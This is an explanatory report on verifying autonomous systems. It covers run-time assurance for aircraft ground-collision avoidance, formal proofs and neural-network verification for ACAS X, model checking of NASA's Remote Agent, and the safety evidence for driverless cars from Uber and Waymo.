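| 50 m/s | 50 m | 31 m | 25 m | 106 m |
| 100 m/s | 100 m | 125 m | 25 m | 250 m |
| 150 m/s | 150 m | 281 m | 25 m | 456 m |

When an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second, the monitor leaves the pilot in control above 250 metres. It needs only height and descent speed, however many factors influenced the pilot's decision to dive. If height and speed each have 1,000 possible values, there are a million combinations. Testers can check just the takeover height for each of the 1,000 speeds, because extra height can only help at a given speed. An engineer can also prove the takeover formula correct for every speed at once.

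### What engineers still have to prove

The proof depends on the accuracy of the numbers in it. Suppose the terrain map shows the ground 30 metres lower than it really is. The monitor takes over the aircraft descending at 100 metres a second at a calculated height of 250 metres, but the true height is only 220 metres. The 25-metre margin is smaller than the error, so the aircraft hits the ground. Engineers therefore have to validate the map and the navigation data as well as the monitor's code.

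They also have to show that the backup performs as the formula assumes. If a heavy load reduces the upward acceleration from 40 to 30 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 167 metres to stop its descent instead of 125. The extra 42 metres exceed the margin. The aircraft also crashes if it takes 1.3 seconds to begin its pull instead of one, because it loses another 30 metres.

The monitor also detects danger with a delay. Suppose it checks ten times a second and measures the aircraft at just above 250 metres. Immediately afterwards, the pilot pushes the nose down and the descent accelerates at 20 metres per second squared. By the next check, the aircraft is about 10 metres lower and descending at 102 metres a second. Recovering from there leaves only about 8 metres of the original margin. To prove the aircraft safe, engineers need a limit on the worst that the pilot, or an untrusted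 program, can do between checks.

A larger margin would cover more of these errors but would interfere more often. With a margin of 100 metres, the monitor would take over at 325 metres. It would then override a pilot who, with the wings already level, planned to pull out at 300 metres and would have stopped the descent safely at 175. The requirement not to interfere with normal flying therefore limits how much uncertainty the margin can cover.

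A real F-16 flies over hills, in many attitudes and with different loads, so its monitor's calculation is much harder. The Department of Defense said in its 2025 guidebook that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Doing so is still a smaller problem than testing every decision a pilot might make, because the monitor only has to predict the next few seconds.

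The monitor must also keep working when the main controller fails, which is difficult if they share equipment. Before the Taiwanese F-16 disappeared in January 2026, its pilot reported a software anomaly. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that people should not blame the loss on the absence of Auto GCAS, because the system gets its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. His comment does not establish what caused the loss, but testers would have to examine that dependency.

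### How much testing a monitor saves

If engineers can show that the monitor, switch and backup work, they need less evidence that the main controller will never fly into the ground, because a mistake by that controller leads to a pull-up instead of a crash. The Department of Defense describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that can surround any algorithm with a suitable interface, however complex. The wrapper lets testers try unproven software in flight with less risk to the aircraft. They can also use the data the monitor records as evidence for certification.

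The guidebook also recommends reducing testing through *code isolation*, which separates safety-critical software from the rest. Developers test changes to the critical part thoroughly but can run fewer tests on changes elsewhere, provided they prove that those changes cannot affect the critical part. For example, they could update the route-planning software without repeating every test of the ground-collision monitor. Run-time assurance adds verification and validation work, because engineers have to check the monitor and backup as well as the aircraft they protect.

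A monitor reduces the required evidence only for the danger it covers. Auto GCAS has no information about whether a pilot has chosen the right target, so an F-16 that attacks the wrong building from a safe height will not trigger it. The same limit applies to monitors on uncrewed combat aircraft. Engineers also need to know how often the main controller triggers the backup. An aircraft whose controller provoked a pull-up on every approach would avoid the ground but never complete its mission. The cautious helicopter at Twentynine Palms had a similar weakness, refusing sites that a pilot would have used.

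Run-time assurance also requires a backup that is safe whenever the monitor triggers it. Pulling up usually works because the air above is empty, but another aircraft may be there. Unlike mapped terrain, another aircraft can also turn into the escape path after the recovery has begun. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a companion system that automatically avoids other aircraft, and have combined it with Auto GCAS.

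### Advice from a table

Regulators require all large commercial aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which was developed in the 1970s and warns crews of other aircraft. It has prevented several collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, even though both crews had received TCAS instructions. The FAA developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS.

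*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes the version of ACAS X for aircraft with pilots. It is meant to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It issues no advisory until it detects a possible collision, then gives the pilot one of 16 advisories about vertical speed to carry out, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more".

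Engineers built the logic of ACAS X with a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action leads to several possible next states with stated probabilities, instead of writing a separate rule for each situation. They divided the aircraft's positions and speeds into a grid, then set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for issuing an advisory. They used dynamic programming to calculate the expected score of each action at each grid point, assuming the best available actions would follow. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores at the surrounding grid points, uses them to estimate each action's score in the current situation, and chooses the best action, with some additional rules of thumb.

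Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of one. If the chance of a near collision without an advisory is 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is 10 points. An advisory that reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000 brings the expected penalty down to 1 + 1 = 2 points, so ACAS X issues it. If the aircraft are further apart and the chances are 1 in 20,000 without an advisory and 1 in 200,000 with one, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.05 points, so ACAS X doesn't issue the advisory. The penalties, which are invented here, balance safety against distraction in much the same way as the margin in Auto GCAS.

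The core table has five dimensions and 29,212,664 regions between grid points, or about 31 divisions in each dimension. A table this size is feasible because the decision needs so few variables. A table with ten dimensions divided as finely would have about 850 trillion regions.

### The pilot in the model

The scores also depend on how quickly the pilot follows the advice. For most advisories, the specification assumes a delay of five seconds and then an acceleration of a quarter of g. When ACAS X strengthens an earlier advisory, the specification assumes three seconds and a third of g.

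In a simple example, two aircraft are at the same height, and one must climb 100 feet before they meet. Its pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). After five seconds, the pilot starts to accelerate upwards at about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the required climb rate 3.1 seconds later, having gained 39 feet, and gains the remaining 61 feet in another 2.4 seconds. It therefore completes the climb about 10.6 seconds after the advisory. If the pilot took ten seconds to respond instead of five, the aircraft would have climbed only about a foot at 10.6 seconds.

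Boeing made a similar assumption when it expected pilots to counteract MCAS immediately. The ACAS X model at least represents the pilot's response as numbers that engineers can change, so they can recalculate the table for a slower pilot and compare the results. But the new table does not show how often a real pilot will misunderstand or ignore an advisory.

### Proving that the advice is safe

Cleaveland and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the ACAS X software directly, because the core table alone produces at least half a trillion cases. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by defining *safe regions*. A region is safe for an advisory if an aircraft that starts there and follows the advisory in any permitted way cannot come too close to the other aircraft. The proof covers pilots who climb at the minimum rate as well as those who climb faster.

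Engineers can then compare the table with these regions. If ACAS X recommends a climb from a position inside the safe region for that climb, the proof guarantees the required separation as long as its assumptions hold. If the position lies outside the region, engineers have found a case to investigate. The formulas use symbols for quantities such as the pilot's acceleration, so researchers do not need a new proof each time a value changes.

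The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The paper presents a program that automatically derives an explicit formula for the safe region. The program removes much of the labour but keeps the proof's simplified geometry, which treats each encounter as two aircraft approaching each other in one vertical plane.

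The early proofs also assumed that the other aircraft, called the intruder, would fly straight at constant speed. At Überlingen, both crews were manoeuvring. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore modelled the encounter as a game in which the two aircraft make independent decisions. In some versions the intruder can change its climb rate, and in another it can turn. The researchers proved that from any position in the safe region, the protected aircraft can avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within set limits.

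These limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. The result shows only that a safe response exists, and a pilot still has to choose it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses ACAS X to demonstrate a way of preserving proofs when engineers rewrite a model. It notes that the earlier models are safe only under assumptions about things such as the pilot's reaction time.

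### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, gives horizontal advice. It can recommend a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. An uncrewed aircraft can carry out the turn automatically, which removes the uncertainty about a pilot's reaction time. In the climbing example, an immediate response would reduce the manoeuvre from 10.6 seconds to 5.6. But automatic execution also removes a person who might notice that the advice is wrong, so the advice needs stronger evidence.

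The early ACAS Xu table needed more than two gigabytes of memory, which worried developers because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs (the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft) and outputs a score for each of the five possible advisories.

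Compressing the table into a neural network created a new problem for testers. They can list every entry in a table, but a network accepts any value in a continuous range and might behave unexpectedly between two tested points. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many random encounters without a failure would put the failure rate below 2 in a million, provided the encounters resembled real flights, but would not rule out the existence of a dangerous input.

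Each network contains 300 nodes called *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Once one of these two cases is fixed for every node, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods handle easily. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes the result as an exponential increase in the state space that the solver must explore.

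Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of those combinations. It first lets a node's output break the ReLU rule, then corrects the violations one at a time while keeping the rest of the equations consistent. It considers a node's two cases separately only if repeated corrections fail. It also uses limits on the inputs to rule cases out. For example, if a node calculates x − 3 and the property concerns values of x between 5 and 10, the total is always positive, so Reluplex can ignore the negative case. Reluplex often needed to consider the two cases separately for only about 10 per cent of the nodes.

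The researchers compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within two minutes, while the best of the other solvers solved three.

They then checked ten properties that the prototype was supposed to have. For each, Reluplex searched for an input that would violate it. If the search ended without finding one, the property held for every input in the stated range.

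| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
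| The advice is consistent within a chosen range of inputs (six properties) | 1 for each | Four proved, one violated, one with no answer in time |

Of the 171 checks, 130 produced a proof, 36 found a violation and five ran out of time. The completed checks took about ten days of computing. One property took 50 hours to check on a single network, even though the network had only five inputs.

People had to interpret the violations. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the worst option even when the intruder was far away, because the networks strongly favoured repeating their previous advice. The researchers reported that this behaviour was acceptable and the property had been stricter than necessary. In the remaining violation, a network disagreed with the original table on one input. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

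Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. They chose five inputs to one network and five sizes of change. For one input, they used Reluplex to find a change of 0.05 on the network's scale that altered the advice, and to prove that no change of 0.025 or less could do so. For another, they proved in about four hours that no change of up to 0.1 could alter the advice. They could prove this stability across all inputs only for small networks.

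A proof that a network gives the expected advice does not show that the advice prevents a collision. To address this, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the work on safe regions. They also warned that they could not completely guarantee Reluplex's results because it used rounded arithmetic. A rounding error could in principle make the solver miss a violation.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use to process images. Networks that process images have far more inputs, and engineers cannot state the properties in terms of distance, direction and speed, as they could for ACAS Xu.

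## NASA's Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent had a much broader job than the collision-avoidance systems. It took over many of the routine decisions that ground staff make for a spacecraft. In May 1999 NASA put it in charge of Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test twelve new technologies. Less than a day into a two-day experiment, it stopped carrying out its plan because of a timing error. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used a model checker to find an almost identical error in another part of the software.

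### Goals in place of commands

Ground staff normally write a spacecraft's timed commands in advance and check that the sequence obeys every known operating constraint. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes this as the work of a large and highly skilled team. Planning this way also limits what testers have to examine, because the spacecraft follows a sequence that people have already reviewed.

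Remote Agent, which NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed, received goals and produced the command sequence itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais et al., 2000) lists only two goals for the flight: to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and to run the ion engine for no more than 12 hours.

The software had three main parts. The *planner* worked out which activities would achieve the goals and when to do them. For example, calculating the orbit required photographs of asteroids, so the planner scheduled camera time and a turn to point the camera at each asteroid. A plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. The *executive* broke each activity into commands, sent them and checked that they had worked.

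The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft and looked for a combination of working and broken components that would explain the readings. During the flight, engineers fed it false readings to simulate a failed sensor, and Remote Agent correctly identified the sensor as the faulty part. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares the task to deciding whether a car's warning light means a faulty engine or a faulty sensor.

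### Testing the planner

The most realistic testbeds used a flight computer and spare spacecraft hardware, and ran no faster than the real spacecraft. On one of them, the team completed only ten tests in four weeks. They ran hundreds more on simpler simulators that could skip the idle hours. Nayak and colleagues report that the team found more than 800 bugs in six months, while Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, report 100 to 200 in 18 months. The totals are so far apart that they probably cover different things.

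Pairwise tests of the planner exposed many bugs but could not reliably catch a problem that depended on three durations at once: the engine's start-up time, the time left until the next session of asteroid photographs, and the time the spacecraft needed to turn towards the first asteroid. The tests also assumed that no turn took more than 20 minutes, but some could take over an hour. In the worst cases, the planner ran out of time before finding a plan.

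These problems emerged in early 1999, too late to redesign the full set of tests. The team concentrated on one factor, when a fault might force Remote Agent to make a new plan. The fault could come in any of the 172,800 seconds in two days, but a small delay usually changes only the timing of a plan, not its structure. Engineers who understood the planner identified 25 times at which the structure would change, then ran 88 tests at, near and between those times.

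The tests revealed two more bugs. They also showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of the possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days, so the team prepared a procedure for that case. Running only one test for every 2,000 or so starting times greatly reduced the testing needed, but it relied on the engineers having found every time at which the structure changed.

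### How threads multiply states

The executive was hard to test for a different reason. It ran several *threads*, sequences of instructions that take turns on one processor. The computer can switch between threads after almost any step, so the same threads can run in many orders. If threads A and B have two steps each, there are six possible orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. Two threads of n steps each can interleave in

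(2n)! / (n! × n!)

ways, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For two threads of ten steps, that is 184,756. Three threads of ten steps can interleave in 30! / (10! × 10! × 10!) ways, or about 5.6 trillion.

Most of these orders are harmless, but one can cause an error if a thread changes something just after another has checked it. Testers have little control over the order, which Havelund and colleagues found to be highly sensitive to the operating system and the other tasks running. Running a test a thousand times may therefore repeat a few common orders and never produce a rare one.

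A model checker can cover every order in which the threads' steps might run because many orders lead to the same state, and it needs to examine what follows from each state only once. Each ten-step thread can be at any of 11 points, from not started to finished, so two threads have 11 × 11 = 121 combined positions and three have 1,331. Shared data multiply this number. One counter with 1,000 possible values could raise the total for three threads to about 1.3 million states, and a counter that rises without limit would make it infinite. Engineers have to simplify the data before they can search the whole model.

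### Model checking the executive in 1997

In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues applied the SPIN model checker to the executive's core services, mainly to the way its tasks avoided conflicts. One task might need the camera on while another tried to turn it off, so each task had to lock the condition it needed in a shared table. A monitoring thread compared the table with the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked condition failed, for instance because the camera lost power, every task that depended on it had to stop.

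The program had about 3,000 lines of code. The researchers rewrote it by hand as a 500-line model that kept little except the operations on the table and a few tasks and conditions. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN then searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, in at most 20 seconds.

The researchers checked two requirements. Every task had to release its locks before it ended, and whenever a locked condition failed, every task that relied on it had to stop eventually. SPIN found five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only wasted time by running some code twice. Remote Agent's programmers thought they probably would not have found the errors any other way.

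One error was in the monitoring thread, which checked for new events and, if there were none, slept until the next one. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the thread missed it, and a failed condition could go undetected. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the check and the sleep inside a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

Every error that SPIN found in the model was also in the program, but nobody had proved that the simplified model preserved all the program's errors. The search therefore could not show that even this part of the executive was free of errors.

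### The deadlock in flight

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999, ground staff received confirmation that Remote Agent had taken control. They were soon alarmed because the planner reached its first plan by a different route from the one they had seen in tests. The plan was sound, and the route differed because the spacecraft and the testbed had different lists of asteroids.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as expected. Its status messages showed that the software was still running but had stopped carrying out the plan altogether. It had not abandoned the plan or merely lost one command. The team sent direct commands to the executive to collect more information, then ended the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the cause.

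Two of the executive's threads depended on messages from each other, and the programmers had left out the critical section around a check and a sleep. The threads stopped each other in four steps:

| Step | First thread | Second thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks for a message and finds none | Still working |
| 2 | Is about to sleep | Sends a message |
| 3 | Goes to sleep, having missed the message | Finishes its work |
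| 4 | Waits for a message | Waits for a reply |

Neither thread could continue, a condition known as *deadlock*. If the message had come slightly earlier, the first thread would have found it during the check, and if it had come slightly later, it would have woken the thread.

The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests at JPL. By the rule of three, the rate could still have been as high as about one per 100 hours, which would give an 18 per cent chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight. This calculation holds only if the tests reproduced the timing in flight, but the testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

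The team wrote a correction, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They had been similarly cautious before the flight. From January 1999, review boards had to approve every change, and the Remote Agent team's own board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each correction altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and the team had less and less time to repeat them.

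Instead, the team designed and tested a six-hour experiment overnight. It ran on Friday 21 May with the faulty code still on board, because the managers thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in such a short time. A lost message left Remote Agent with a false record of the engine's condition, but this did no harm. Together, the two runs met all of the Remote Agent experiment's objectives.

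### A second search for the error

That same Friday, the model-checking group at Ames obtained the executive's source code. They set out to find the error before the flight team returned on Monday, knowing only that it involved messages between the planner and executive processes. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a model of those lines without knowing where their colleagues suspected the error. On Sunday morning the model checker found the deadlock.

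The original code counted messages without limit, so the researchers made the model's counter return to zero at every third message. This kept the number of states small but could have caused a false alarm, because three messages in quick succession would return the counter to its old value, as if no message had arrived. They later built a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "two counters are equal", and used automated logic to keep the simplified program consistent with the original.

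Members of both groups noticed that the flight error resembled the 1997 error, which greatly narrowed the search. *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, a set of slides by Pecheur, one of the researchers, states that verification had already found the flight error two years earlier.

The 1997 search found the same mistake in different code, and programmers did not write the code that failed in flight until after the search had ended. The researchers were evaluating the method and lacked the resources to check the whole executive, so their results supported confidence only in the code they had modelled. But the error they found followed a recognisable pattern, and reviewers could have looked for it in every new part of the program.

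### Time to respond

Ground staff could act as the fallback because the spacecraft could wait. A human fallback works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to take effect < time until harm

Deep Space 1's operators could take hours to decide what to do. Signal travel time added minutes. Space Daily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* gives a round trip of 14 minutes at 126 million kilometres, a distance the spacecraft reached after the experiment. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. Leaving the engine on would eventually have affected its course towards an asteroid it was due to pass in July, but there was time to turn it off. The Lion Air pilots, by contrast, had about six minutes between the first MCAS activation and the crash.

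The designers also allowed a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's conventional fault-protection software, to disable Remote Agent completely. The conventional software would also take over if Remote Agent failed to resolve a fault quickly enough, much like the backup in run-time assurance. On the most realistic testbeds, the team could therefore concentrate on the planned mission and on whether Remote Agent might use up shared resources or send a harmful command. Because Remote Agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software.

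The same arrangement would give much less protection during an orbit insertion, when an engine has to stop at the right moment. Even in this experiment, ground staff lost contact while the spacecraft photographed asteroids for navigation. If a deadlock had occurred during one of those sessions, they could not have noticed it until contact resumed.

### Later practice at NASA

NASA went on to use autonomous software for longer periods, but mostly without checking it as Havelund's group had. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reviews missions up to the Perseverance Mars rover and finds that most of the effort to check the software went into testing and expert reviews. Engineers used SPIN on critical multi-threaded code for the earlier Curiosity rover, but formal methods were otherwise largely limited to *static analysers*, which scan source code for errors without running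 it.

Perseverance's onboard planner, which JPL was preparing for use in 2023, controls most of the rover's activities, including when it wakes and sleeps. Engineers tested the planner on scenarios that included about a year of the rover's operations, reviewed its design and scanned its 56,000 lines of code. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the space shuttle's highly verified flight software. At that rate, the planner would contain five or six defects.

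Chien expects testing and reviews to become less practical as autonomous software grows more complex, but sees several obstacles to replacing them with proof. Engineers would have to write an exact specification of what the planner should do, which could itself be wrong. Their model would have to represent time, power and the geometry of pointing instruments, and few people have the expertise to decide what it can safely leave out.

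*Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a 2026 poster by Lin and Logsdon, interns at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, proposes combining formal methods, benchmarks, testing and run-time assurance for software that includes machine learning. It also proposes matching the evidence to how much authority the software has. The poster is not agency policy, and it lists trying the approach on representative projects as a next step.

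## Driverless cars without a safety driver

Deep Space 1 could coast safely for hours while people worked out what had gone wrong, but a car in traffic may hit someone within seconds. Developers of self-driving cars therefore put a trained *safety driver* behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when the software made a mistake. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, and its rival Cruise later removed the safety drivers from their cars. They then had to show that the software could drive safely by itself, and the most obvious evidence was a long record without serious crashes.

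### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how long that record would have to be. It used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles). By the rule of three, with miles in place of flights, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

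The figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that the cars are safer than people is also expensive. If the human death rate is H and the cars' true rate is r, the distance needed is roughly

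n = r × (1.645 / (H − r))²

Cars that are 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and a test to show this would take about 5 billion miles of driving. Even over that distance, the fleet would have only about an even chance of producing a convincing result, because the number of deaths varies randomly.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out the argument that allowing imperfect cars on public roads before they are proven safe might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but warns that an early crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

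When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, its cars would have passed 275 million miles within days but would need about 42 years to reach 8.8 billion.

Passing 275 million miles would not have settled whether Waymo's cars are as safe as human drivers, even if nobody had died. The national death rate includes motorcycles, lorries and fast rural roads, whereas Waymo has mostly driven passenger cars on city streets. The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the earlier work on ultra-high dependability, points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo keeps changing its software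 and moving into new areas. Its total combines the miles of every version, although most of them are recent because the fleet has grown so quickly.

### The safety driver at Tempe

A safety driver lets a company try unproven software on public roads, much as the safety pilot did on Aurora's helicopter. When the driver takes over, engineers can later work out what the car would have done on its own. A safety driver protects other people only if he or she notices the car's mistake in time.

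At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and the street lights were on. One operator sat in the driver's seat. Most of the following sequence is from reports of the NTSB's findings in Fortune (2019), Smart Cities Dive and Just Auto. The time at which the car began to brake is from a safety engineer's commentary, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*.

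| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| Next 4.4 seconds | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises the emergency but delays braking |
| Less than 1 second before | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car begins to brake |
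| Less than 1 second after | The operator brakes |

The radar detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict her path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* explains that each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Whenever it classified her as unknown, it treated her as stationary. A continuous track would have shown an object moving into the car's lane, whatever its classification.

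Uber's engineers had deliberately built in the braking delay, a feature called *action suppression*, to stop the car from making violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. As a rough calculation of the delay's effect, suppose a car is travelling at 18 metres a second (40 miles an hour), close to the real car's speed, and full braking slows it by 7 metres a second every second. If it starts braking fully when it is 1.2 seconds from the pedestrian, it reaches her at about 10 miles an hour. If it waits until 0.2 seconds, it reaches her at about 37 miles an hour.

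Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The company relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but had not designed the software to alert her when it detected one. Auto GCAS's designers faced a similar choice between acting early and avoiding false alarms, but they used the machine to back up the pilot, while Uber suppressed the machine's response and relied on the operator as the backup.

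The NTSB found that the operator failed to monitor the road because she had been looking at her mobile phone during the trip. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. A driver who has nothing to do for long periods is a weak safeguard against a failure that allows only a few seconds to respond. Uber relied on the kind of assumption about human attention that Boeing made about pilots, but Uber's operators had less training.

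State-space explosion explains only part of the crash. Fortune quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A person crossing away from a crosswalk is an ordinary hazard, and the safety engineer argues in the commentary that any proper process for identifying hazards would have caught the omission. The huge number of states made it harder to find out what the software would do as it reclassified the pedestrian, but testers only needed to list jaywalking as a hazard to start looking.

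Before the NTSB had finished its investigation, Sparrow and colleagues cited the Uber crash as an example of why investigators need to be able to inspect decision-making software. They also cited two crashes in which Tesla cars in Autopilot, a semi-autonomous mode, drove into the back of stationary fire engines at 60 miles an hour. Autopilot leaves the driver responsible for watching the road, so private owners have much the same monitoring task as Uber's operator.

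### Waymo's case for removing the driver

Waymo's cars operate at Level 4 on the automation scale set by the engineering body SAE International. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) explains that a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving without needing a human driver, but only within specified conditions. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Through 2024 its driverless cars stayed off motorways, and its main cities get little snow. These limits removed icy roads and high-speed merging from the conditions the cars had to handle, but left crowded streets where other people make their own decisions.

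Before Waymo releases a new version of its software, it checks the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service against set criteria. It tests how well the car avoids collisions by staging conflicts in simulation and on closed courses, then comparing the car's response with that of a modelled human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. This is a higher standard than an average driver, who may be tired or using a phone.

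In a simulation study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave. The study also covered only crashes that humans had, so it did little to test for mistakes that software would make and a person would not, such as discarding a pedestrian's tracked path whenever it reclassifies her.

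Waymo compiles its evidence into a safety case, its name for an assurance case, to argue that a particular version poses no unreasonable risk. It also commissions independent analysis of the process. But Waymo decides when its software is ready, whereas the FAA has to approve an airliner before it carries passengers. American car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, although California separately requires permits for driverless cars.

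The company uses crash statistics to check the safety case after release, because none exist when the first car drives empty. They could also show that a safety case was wrong, but only after people had been exposed to the risk.

### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo's researchers have published several comparisons of its driverless cars with human drivers in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two of them. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found an 80 per cent lower rate of crashes with a reported injury. The second, from 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

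Waymo uses the same methods for the figures on its website, which cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026. It compares its cars with everyone driving passenger vehicles in the same areas on similar types of road, excluding motorways. It gives extra weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault, including those that injured only people outside its car. The crash counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

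| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance alone cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The more important uncertainty is whether the two groups are comparable. Companies have to report very minor crashes involving automated cars, but about 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the estimate for human drivers over the same distance would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent.

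The human drivers compared with Waymo's cars also include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. This comparison is right for estimating whether replacing today's traffic with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but it does not show that the software drives better than a careful, sober person. Waymo has not produced a crash rate for careful, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Naval officials compare an autonomous helicopter with a qualified pilot, which is a different standard from the average driver.

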